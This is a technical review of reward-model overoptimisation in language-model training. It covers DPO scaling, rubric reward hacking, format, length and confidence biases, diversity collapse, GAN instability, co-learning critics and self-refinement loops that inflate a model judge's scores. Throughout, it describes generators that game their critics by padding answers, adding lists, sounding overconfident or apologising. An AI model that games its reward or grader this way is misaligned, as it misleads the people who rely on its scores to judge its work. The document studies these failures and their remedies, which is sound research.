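Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the generator directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They do this by rearranging the formula for the optimal generator so that a reply's reward depends on how much its probability has changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used three such methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As divergence grew, the models' win rate again rose and then fell. When the limits on divergence were loose, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data.

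The smallest generators in these experiments overoptimised soonest, whereas Gao and colleagues found that generator size had little effect. This may be because a DPO generator is also its own reward model, so a smaller generator has a smaller reward model.

How far developers can safely optimise also depends on how many comparisons they have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In its theory, the best attainable gain from M comparisons and a divergence of K is roughly √min(log M, K), so further optimisation adds nothing once K passes log M. Doubling the data therefore raises this limit on useful divergence by only about 0.7, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best attainable gain by about 41%.

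In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M fitted the height of the peak closely, but log M fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. The fits cover only the height of the peak, not how far quality falls beyond it.

Many recent systems use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Answer quality can still peak and then decline during training, even though explicit criteria should be harder to exploit than a single overall score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to a separate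 set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined where the undeserved credit comes from. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. GPT-4o-mini's most common error was to give full credit when only half of a two-part requirement was met.

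A more accurate checker kept the share between 15% and 21%, but judges who rated answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model.

### Length, lists and confidence

Mahmoud and colleagues found that their trained model's answers became more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Such criteria give a generator a reason to add claims and little reason to leave any out. Meeting more of these criteria correlated with longer answers and lower overall ratings, but may not have caused them.

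Reward models also respond to style when the content stays roughly the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared reward models' choices with human raters'. The models preferred the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People mostly liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

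In the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.64 points. If 20% of a generator's replies were structured initially, optimisation pressure of β = 4 would multiply the odds of a structured reply by exp(4 × 0.64), or about 13, and raise the share to 76%. A moderate human preference can therefore make structured replies the usual format even when the reward model has no errors.

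*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that people and reward models also favour links, bold text and emojis. A reward model developed a strong format bias even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data, and both best-of-N and repeated rounds of DPO exploited such biases. Formatting is easy to exploit because changing it usually takes less effort than improving the answer.

Length bias in reward models no longer always favours longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and wordy versions of correct answers to maths questions. An older reward model gave the wordy versions higher scores, but some state-of-the-art ones penalised them. Optimising a generator against these newer reward models could make its answers too brief.

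Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token, or word fragment, in its answers. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

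Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other ways shortening answers could make them less accurate.

The lack of an effect in the runs without a penalty is surprising. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence, and that models trained with RLHF were consistently overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues started from a model that had already undergone preference training, so some of the usual increase may have happened before their experiment began. A biased critic therefore doesn't always visibly change the generator trained against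 it.

### A narrower range of answers

A more extreme style and a narrower range of outputs are separate changes. A generator could double the length of every answer and still give just as many different answers, or it could repeat one ordinary answer every time. To tell these changes apart, researchers need to measure both the average level of a trait and how much outputs vary.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity at each training stage of Olmo 3, an open family of models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned to reason at length before answering, while the "Instruct" version answered directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

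| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of diversity came from imitating example answers, which involves no critic. Preference training removed a lot more from Instruct but little from Think, which had little left. The final stage mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so it is weak evidence about reward models. Still, anyone who compares only the original and finished models could easily blame the critic for narrowing that happened before it was introduced.

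Training can make a model's responses more similar in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. About 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, compared with 38% on a programming test.

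The narrowing was in Think's weights. Preventing Think from reasoning before it answered made it less accurate on hard tasks but didn't restore its diversity. Training on more varied examples partly reversed the narrowing. Instruct, which began as a copy of Think after the imitation stage, regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost.

Training against a critic can also narrow the range of a model's answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on fixed rubrics ended up giving repetitive, template-like answers. Its gold score fell during the same training, so an outside judge's rating alone would have shown only part of the change.

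### What the remedies achieve

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept the generator closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Stopping early requires a way to locate the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found one using the generator's own probabilities. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator starts to follow the rubric even when it isn't in the prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

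An ensemble uses several reward models and combines their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting points when they disagree. If an answer exploits an error in only one of five models, taking the lowest score gives it no benefit. But if all five models add half a point for bullet points, the lowest score also rises by half a point. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

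Yang and colleagues aim for a similar effect with a single checker. At each training step, they randomly ignore some of the rubric's criteria, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. When they ignored about half, the gold score on science questions averaged 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% when they ignored none, but it still fell 16 points from its peak.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria all require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further.

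Another approach is to make the critic more accurate on the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that errors near the top of the critic's ranking do the most damage, because the exponential formula gives those answers the most weight. If a critic reverses the order of the better half of all answers and ranks the rest correctly, a generator under extreme pressure will produce answers of only median quality. If the critic reverses the worse half instead, the generator will still reach the best answers.

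The starting generator rarely writes excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt and added criteria that distinguished them, then repeated the process with new pairs. For one medical prompt, the new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

On health questions, the generator won 34.4% of comparisons against a fixed rival model when trained with the refined rubrics, and 21.7% when trained with the original ones. The refined rubrics delayed overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Their rankings still matched GPT-4.1's on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% with the original rubrics, counting ties as errors.

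Developers can also retrain a reward model on pairs of answers in which the padded or flattering one is labelled as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that this reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but they didn't train a generator against the corrected models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved the optimisation pressure elsewhere, so researchers have to optimise a generator against the corrected critic and check what else has changed. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

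### A gold model is not a person

Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. They name this second gap as the main limit of their work. If both models overrate confident answers, making the generator more confident will raise both scores and look like an improvement. The measured peak could then come after people would notice a decline.

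Zhang and colleagues' experiments are especially open to this problem because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. They chose this setup to study the rubrics without a mismatch between the source of the preferences and the judge, and they also used benchmarks with criteria written by experts. Yang and colleagues used a gold judge from a different company than their training checker, which makes shared errors less likely. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human graders about as much as the human graders agreed with each other. But this check covered decisions about individual criteria, and their results show that meeting more criteria doesn't always make an answer better.

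The second gap can be large. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs of answers. When one answer was vaguer or contained more jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time, usually because the models favoured the vague or jargon-filled answer. An experiment that used one of these models as the gold standard could therefore have scored vaguer answers as better.

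## Experiments in which the critic also learns

A critic that trains alongside the generator can learn to give lower scores to answers that exploit it once they become common, which a fixed reward model cannot do. This should make overoptimisation harder. The oldest and best understood design of this kind is the GAN, in which the generator and critic can keep adapting to each other without converging. More recent experiments with language models suggest that a learning critic is most reliable when something outside the loop checks its judgements.

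### Why an ideal GAN matches its data

The GAN objective, which the discriminator trains to raise and the generator to lower, is a sum over images. Each image x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), and the discriminator can choose its score for each image separately. The contribution is largest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which happens when p_data/D equals p_g/(1 − D). Solving for D gives the best discriminator's score:

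$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Suppose 2% of real photographs have lurid colours. If 10% of the generator's photographs are lurid, the critic scores lurid ones 2/(2 + 10), or 0.17, and ordinary ones 0.52, so the generator can raise its average score by making fewer lurid ones. If only 1% are lurid, the critic scores lurid ones 0.67 and ordinary ones 0.50, so the generator can raise its average score by making more. The two kinds score the same only when 2% of the generator's photographs are lurid.

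Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution, which is zero only when the two are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the data distribution exactly. If it overproduces a style, the score for that style falls. A fixed reward model doesn't make this correction. In the earlier example of a striking style, the one-point bonus stayed the same however common the style became, and the style grew from 2% of replies to 53%.

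### How the chase goes wrong

This argument assumes that the discriminator is optimal after every change in the generator. In practice both networks learn in small steps, so the generator is always responding to a slightly outdated discriminator.

If the discriminator stops learning, the generator's best response is to make only the highest-scoring image, because its objective is then an average score over its own outputs and nothing in it rewards variety. If lurid photographs score 0.67 and ordinary ones 0.50, enough training would leave a generator that makes only lurid photographs. Once the discriminator has adjusted to this generator, lurid photographs score 0.02 and ordinary ones score 1, so the best response is to make no lurid ones. A GAN can therefore pass through both extremes during training, even though its ideal end point lies between the two.

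Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, reproduced this chase in a simplified model. The real data formed eight small clusters in a circle, and 2,000 movable points stood in for the generator's outputs. When each point followed only the slope of the discriminator's score at its own position, the points spread out and covered all eight clusters. When each point also responded to the slopes at all the other points, each weighted a fifth as much as its own, the points stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

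This is the form of mode collapse that people often see in GANs. A real generator's outputs are coupled in a similar way because they all depend on one set of weights. An update that improves one output also changes the others.

### A game with two numbers

A much smaller game shows why the generator and discriminator may never settle. Suppose the real data lie at 0 on a line and the generator's only output is at θ. The discriminator scores any point x as −ψx and adjusts ψ to raise the real score minus the generated one, V = θψ. The generator adjusts θ to lower V. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the output matches the data and the discriminator scores every point the same.

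If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are θ − ηψ and ψ + ηθ. Squaring and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2 + \psi_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

Every step therefore moves the pair further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, 100 steps multiply the squared distance by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the distance itself by about 1.6.

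The output overshoots because the discriminator's slope depends on where the output was before. By the time the output θ reaches the real data at 0, the slope ψ has been growing for a while, so the next step carries the output past the data. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. If the generator and discriminator update alternately instead of simultaneously, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

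Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues point out in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) that averaging each player's values over the whole run solves toy games of this kind. Their guarantee requires the generator's loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) and the discriminator's payoff to be concave (dome-shaped), but deep networks usually meet neither condition.

### Would a better discriminator help?

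*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) compares an optimal discriminator with one that learns by small steps. In its model, the real data come from two overlapping bell curves centred at −0.5 and 0.5, and the generator has to find the two centres. The discriminator marks up to two intervals in which real data should be more common than generated data. Li and colleagues prove that if the discriminator picks the best intervals after every step, the generator converges from essentially any start in which its two centres differ.

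In the next experiment, the discriminator improved its intervals by gradient steps, as real GANs do. In runs of 3,000 steps from many pairs of starting centres, with 120 random discriminators for each pair, the generator often failed to get close to the real distribution. In one example the two centres swung wildly and then merged. In another the generator stopped in the wrong place because the discriminator no longer gave it a gradient to follow. Letting the discriminator take many more steps than the generator didn't reliably solve the problem. A method that accounts for the discriminator's next five steps succeeded more often but still failed from many starting points.

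Part of the trouble was that learning could make the discriminator worse. If one of its intervals lies entirely where generated data are more common than real data, gradient steps shrink the interval until it has no width. The interval can't reopen after that, and it contributes nothing further to the generator's training. A sound objective therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, even in a very easy problem. The generator in this model has only two numbers to learn, though, so the model can't show how often large networks fail in this way.

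### What gradient penalties fix

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from changing its score sharply between similar images. In the θψ game the slope of the score is ψ, so a penalty of strength c subtracts cψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium after 100 steps is 1.6 times its starting value with no penalty, less than 1% with c = 1, and 37% with c = 10. A moderate penalty damps the oscillation, but a very strong one weakens the discriminator so much that the generator learns slowly.

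Durr and colleagues also found that regularisers of intermediate strength worked best in their cluster model. They compare the effect to damping in a physical oscillator.

Kodali and colleagues noticed that mode collapse often coincides with very steep discriminator scores around some real images. They hypothesise that steep scores draw the generator into a bad local equilibrium. Penalising the steepness made small networks trained on handwritten digits more stable, but they warn that too strong a penalty can lead the discriminator to give a real image and a noisy copy of it the same score. They leave the cycling problem to later work.

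### GANs for text

GANs had much less success with text. An image generator can use the discriminator's gradient to change pixels slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so text generators had to rely on noisier reinforcement learning. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier systems began with ordinary language-model training and added only a little adversarial training, which didn't improve on the ordinary models.

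Their own system, ScratchGAN, learned without that head start by using large batches and a separate reward for every word. It performed about as well as an ordinary language model of the time on some measures of quality and variety. But its perplexity on news text was 154, compared with 42 for the ordinary model. A perplexity of 154 means that it predicted each word of real text about as well as a guess among 154 equally likely options.

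### Four learning critics for language models

In most recent loops for language models, the learning critic looks for faults or predicts which answer is better, rather than telling real text from generated text. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to find bugs in code and factual errors, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains one to find wrong steps in mathematical solutions. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a reward model that keeps updating during RLHF. The critic in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* writes advice on drafts of creative writing and research reports.

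| What the critic assesses | What the generator learns to do | What earns the critic reward | What checks the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and code | Write text in which the critic's objections fail | Naming a real fault | Wikipedia or a test run |
| Mathematical steps | Write wrong steps that the critic accepts | Classifying a step correctly | A reference solution |
| Chat answers and summaries (R2M) | Score highly with the critic | Widening the gap between its own best- and worst-scored answers | Nothing during training |
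| Writing and research reports | Write more like its own improved drafts | Advice that is valid, followed and effective | A larger language model |

### Critics with an outside check

In RLAC's biography task, the generator might write about Michael Jackson, and the critic names one claim that is likely to be false. An automatic fact-checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns a point and the generator earns nothing. Otherwise the generator earns the point. Because the critic looks for the weakest claim, the system doesn't have to check every claim.

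When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact during training gave a similar 87%, but took 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. Training against a fixed reward model reached only 72%, and on four-sentence biographies it lowered the share from 70% to 65%.

The same fact-checker supplied the reward and measured the results, so a generator that had learned to exploit the checker's errors would also have scored well. The evidence from programming avoids this problem because it comes from separate benchmarks, though the gains are much smaller. One coding model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6 when it trained with a learning critic, compared with 55.3 when it trained with a fixed reward model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the learning critic raised the score from 91.5% to 93.3%, while the fixed reward model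 lowered it to 89.0%.

*RLAC* also tests what happens when the critic is frozen, meaning it stops learning. In the programming task, the critic tries to write a test that the generator's code will fail. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34%, because the generator learned to get past the kinds of test that critic wrote. When the critic kept learning, the share stayed above 39%.

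The comparison for biographies is less one-sided than it first appears. These are the average results for the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |
| Learning critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |

*RLAC* describes the frozen critic's high score as superficial, because the generator achieved it partly by stating fewer facts. That seems a little harsh, since the generator also made fewer errors than any other version, and some users would prefer a shorter biography with fewer mistakes. The last row matters more for the design of learning critics. Training brought no improvement when random verdicts replaced the fact-checker's, so letting a critic learn doesn't help if its reward is unrelated to the truth.

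*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the generator to train the critic. The generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution. It earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the critic accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the critic rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the step is correct by comparing it with the reference.

The loop taught the generator to write more convincing errors, as its reward required. In one puzzle, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 on the second. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd numbers on the die. After 3,000, it correctly found a chance of 2/6 if the first roll was odd and 1/6 if it was even, but then averaged the two equally to get 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the first roll has only a one-in-three chance of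 being odd.

The resulting critic was useful for training other models. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, answered 43.2% of questions correctly on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics exam problems. Training with the new critic raised this to 58.6%, compared with 51.6% for a critic trained without an adversary and 48.2% for a reward based only on final answers. The model got better at answering correctly, not just at scoring well with the critic, though a correct answer doesn't prove that every step of the reasoning was sound.

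The researchers also had to deal with the kind of cycling found in GANs, so they used "optimistic" updates. Each model doubles its current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which partly accounts for the other model's next update. In the θψ game with η = 0.1, 100 optimistic updates shrink the distance from equilibrium to 61% of its starting value, while 100 ordinary updates increase it to 1.6 times that value. Without the optimistic updates, the accuracy of a model using the critic to choose its steps fell from 91.0% to 84.6% on a standard mathematics benchmark.

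### Critics without one

The reward model in R2M also receives the generator's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the generator computes as it processes an answer. After each generator update, R2M takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, labels the higher-scored one as better, and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. R2M has no fact-checker or reference solution, and people supply no new labels.

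In Huang and colleagues' tests, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of chat answers, was 34.5% with R2M and 28.4% with a fixed reward model. Its answers were also about 8% shorter with R2M. The reward model's agreement with the labels in a separate set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

Surprisingly, a critic can improve by learning from its own rankings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states, and one of their controls supports that explanation. When they updated a reward model from its own scores without giving it the hidden states, it did slightly better than the fixed reward model on chat answers. But it did worse on summaries of Reddit posts, where the generator's win rate was 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for the fixed reward model and 81.6% for R2M.

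Huang and colleagues illustrate ordinary overoptimisation with a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Because apologising earned a high reward, the generator kept doing it until training collapsed. The example concerns a conventional reward model, and it isn't clear that R2M's way of learning would correct the error. If an apologetic answer has the highest score, R2M labels it as better, and the next update could strengthen the preference for apologies.

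The hidden states might prevent this. In a separate test, exploitative and normal answers produced different hidden states, with an average similarity of 0.45 between the two groups, compared with 0.67 and 0.75 within them. To test whether the hidden states help, researchers could start R2M with a reward model known to favour apologies and measure whether the bias shrinks.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trains a writing critic on scores from a 120-billion-parameter judge model, which reads the draft, the critic's advice and the revision, and rates the advice from 1 to 10. The generator then trains on revisions that a judge that hadn't seen the advice preferred to the original drafts. After three rounds of alternating updates, the generator's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, rose from 72.3 to 76.7. Training the critic once and then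 freezing it gave 76.0, so most of the gain didn't require a critic that kept adapting.

Human readers saw a larger difference. Three students compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and a majority preferred the version with the adapting critic on 36 prompts and the version with the frozen critic on five. Accuracy doesn't seem to have declined. The share of reference points that the research reports contradicted fell slightly, from 1.15% to 1.03%.

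The critic's reward still depends on one model's judgments. As a check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions, and it chose the same best candidate as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it unlikely that the critic merely learned one judge's quirks, but the two models could share a preference, such as for polished prose, that this check wouldn't detect.

### Do fault-finding critics invent faults?

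Rewarding a critic for finding faults could teach it to report faults that aren't there. Whether it does should depend largely on how training scores false alarms. RLAC's critic gets a reward of 1 for a real fault and 0 for an invented one, but it has to name a fault every time, so it can't approve a text that has no errors.

The mathematical critic can accept or reject a step, and it earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If a step has probability p of being wrong, rejecting it earns 2p − 1 on average and accepting it earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting is therefore better only when the step is more likely wrong than right. Half of the critic's training steps come from reference solutions, so a critic that rejected everything would average zero at best.

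This seems to have worked. On human-labelled steps, the trained critic had higher precision and recall than the critics it was compared with. A critic that had simply become more suspicious would have done worse on one of the two. The automatic comparison with a reference could still cause some false alarms by counting valid but unusual steps as wrong.

*RLAC* directly tracks false alarms, in which the critic flags a correct fact. By round 16, about 60% of the learning critic's flags were false alarms, but the generator had become much more accurate by then, leaving fewer errors to find. About 82% of the generator's facts were correct at the end of training, so a critic that flagged facts at random would have raised a false alarm about 82% of the time. The learning critic found a real error in roughly 40% of its attempts, about twice the random rate. The frozen critic's false alarm rate was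 about 81%, little better than chance.

False alarms can become more common even if the critic doesn't change. Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. When half of all claims are wrong, 90% of its flags are right, but when only 5% of claims are wrong, about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. The critic will therefore tend to look worse as the generator improves, and a critic that must always object will eventually object mostly to correct work.

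The available evidence suggests that bad criticism does modest harm. In RLAC's first rounds, when the critic often flagged trivial or non-existent errors, the generator's share of correct facts fell from 65.3% to 64.1%. In a control condition of the writing experiment, the generator revised its draft using advice written for a different text, which is close to a list of invented faults. Its score rose by 0.55 points, compared with 0.97 when it revised with no advice and 2.78 with advice written for its own draft. The generator may have ignored much of the advice that didn't fit.

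None of this shows what happens when the critic is rewarded only for convincing another model that its criticism is right. Such a critic could be rewarded as much for inventing a fault as for finding a real one. The writing study gives some reason for concern, because a judge rated the advice of larger untrained critics more highly, yet on average the revisions improved hardly any more than they did with smaller critics.

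### How far the GAN analogy holds

People often compare RLHF to a GAN because both train a generator against a learned critic, but the two differ most in how they treat extremes. A GAN's discriminator sees real examples throughout training, and its score for a style falls when the generator uses that style more often than it appears in the real data. A reward model scores each answer separately, and it often gives a higher reward for more of a trait, however much the answer already has. RLHF also usually has no term that rewards matching a collection of real human answers.

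The nearest equivalent in RLHF is the KL penalty. After the penalty, the reward for a single answer is

$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This does fall as the answer becomes more common. For comparison, the optimal discriminator in a GAN satisfies

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = -\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}$$

A generator rewarded with this quantity would be penalised only for departing from the real data. RLHF instead penalises departure from the starting generator, and adds a separate reward that can outweigh this penalty. An ideal GAN's output therefore matches the real data, whereas ideal RLHF settles where the reward and the penalty balance, which can be far from anything people write.

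Letting the critic learn doesn't remove this difference. RLAC's critic reduces the reward for false claims, but it wouldn't penalise a biography that was accurate but absurdly overexcited. If the judge in the writing experiment scored vivid prose higher, a critic that adapted to each new generator could keep finding ways to make it more vivid.

The analogy works better for instability. Any two models that learn from each other can cycle, and outputs produced by the same weights can shift together from one style to another. The language-model experiments have been too short to show whether this is a serious problem. The writing loop ran for only three rounds, and it and RLAC both used DPO, which ties each update to a reference model.

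A critic that learns will restrain an exaggerated style only if its training teaches it to score that style lower. Answers written by people could teach it this, playing the role that real images play in a GAN, and so could people's choices between restrained and exaggerated versions of the same answer.

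## Models that judge their own work

If a model that judges its own answers has learned a false fact, it may state that fact in an answer and then accept it when judging. Researchers have found the judge's scores rising while quality stayed flat or fell, both in loops that only revise text and in loops that train the model on its own verdicts. The size of the effect depends on what the judge can see and how often the model was wrong to begin with.

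### Revision without training

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine, the loop from the table-tennis example, on seven tasks using GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Self-Refine helped most on open-ended writing. GPT-4's revised chat replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, its coverage score rose from 15% to 45%.

The loop barely improved accuracy in grade-school mathematics. ChatGPT's score rose from 74.8% to 75.0%. Its feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five percentage points, so they could fix some errors that they couldn't find. In a sample of unsuccessful revisions of code and mathematics, 94% failed because the feedback put the error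 in the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix, and only 6% failed because the model carried out good advice badly.

These results compare revised answers with first drafts. They don't show whether the model's own scores remain accurate as the rounds go on.

### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model's scores with human scores as the model revised 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of the model acted as judge, giving written advice and scores out of ten, and another acted as author, rewriting each essay over five rounds. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

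Pan and colleagues hired 23 human raters, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and gave them the same rubric. Three people scored each version of an essay. Nobody scored more than one draft from the same series of revisions, which made it harder to reward a draft just for being newer.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the raters agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which both rated as improving throughout. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

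In one published example, a student's essay about leading a school choral-speaking team ends with a joke, asking whether the writer had mentioned that the team reached the top three. After feedback from the judge that the essay needed deeper reflection, GPT-3.5 followed the joke with two sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's view of leadership. The judge raised the essay's score for depth from 7 to 9 and praised the reflection. The addition follows the feedback, but it spoils the ending. In the next round GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, and the judge cut its score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the variation in these scores is noise.

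GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. This may mean that more capable models are less prone to the effect, though two models are too few to establish that.

The experiment also included an "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric, which scored one essay at a time without the earlier conversation. Its scores did not affect the revisions. For GPT-3.5, the offline scores stayed close to the human scores, so the model's scores became inflated only inside the loop. Perhaps the judge in the loop was partly giving higher scores to revisions that followed its advice, which neither the offline judge nor the human raters had seen.

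Pan and colleagues then varied how much of the conversation the author and the judge could see, giving each either one or three previous rounds. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when both saw one round, and wider when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs saw more in total than the pair that saw one round each. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. But each combination had only 23 starting essays, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a smaller gap in the mismatched pairs.

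Developers could use this result by having a fresh copy of the model score the final draft. But the offline judge was accurate on essays that nobody had revised to raise its scores, and it might be less accurate if the loop began using them.

### Newer models

Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure slightly different things, and they use checklists or other models instead of human raters. *RefineBench* (2025) asked 34 models to improve their answers over five turns and checked the results against a list of requirements. Without guidance, the proprietary reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8% and +2.6%. These models improved much more when told which requirements they had missed. Finding the faults was harder for them than fixing them, as in the early mathematics results.

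In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. With randomness switched off, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract stabilised, and none drifted towards an extreme. However, the instructions required GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, which left little room for drift, and no judge scored the revisions during the loop.

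A Gemini model later rated ten of these abstracts and preferred the final version every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose by 0.6 points with the first revision and by another 0.9 over the next nine, even though most of those nine changed less than 2% of the text. Without human ratings, it is hard to know whether such small edits justified the larger rise.

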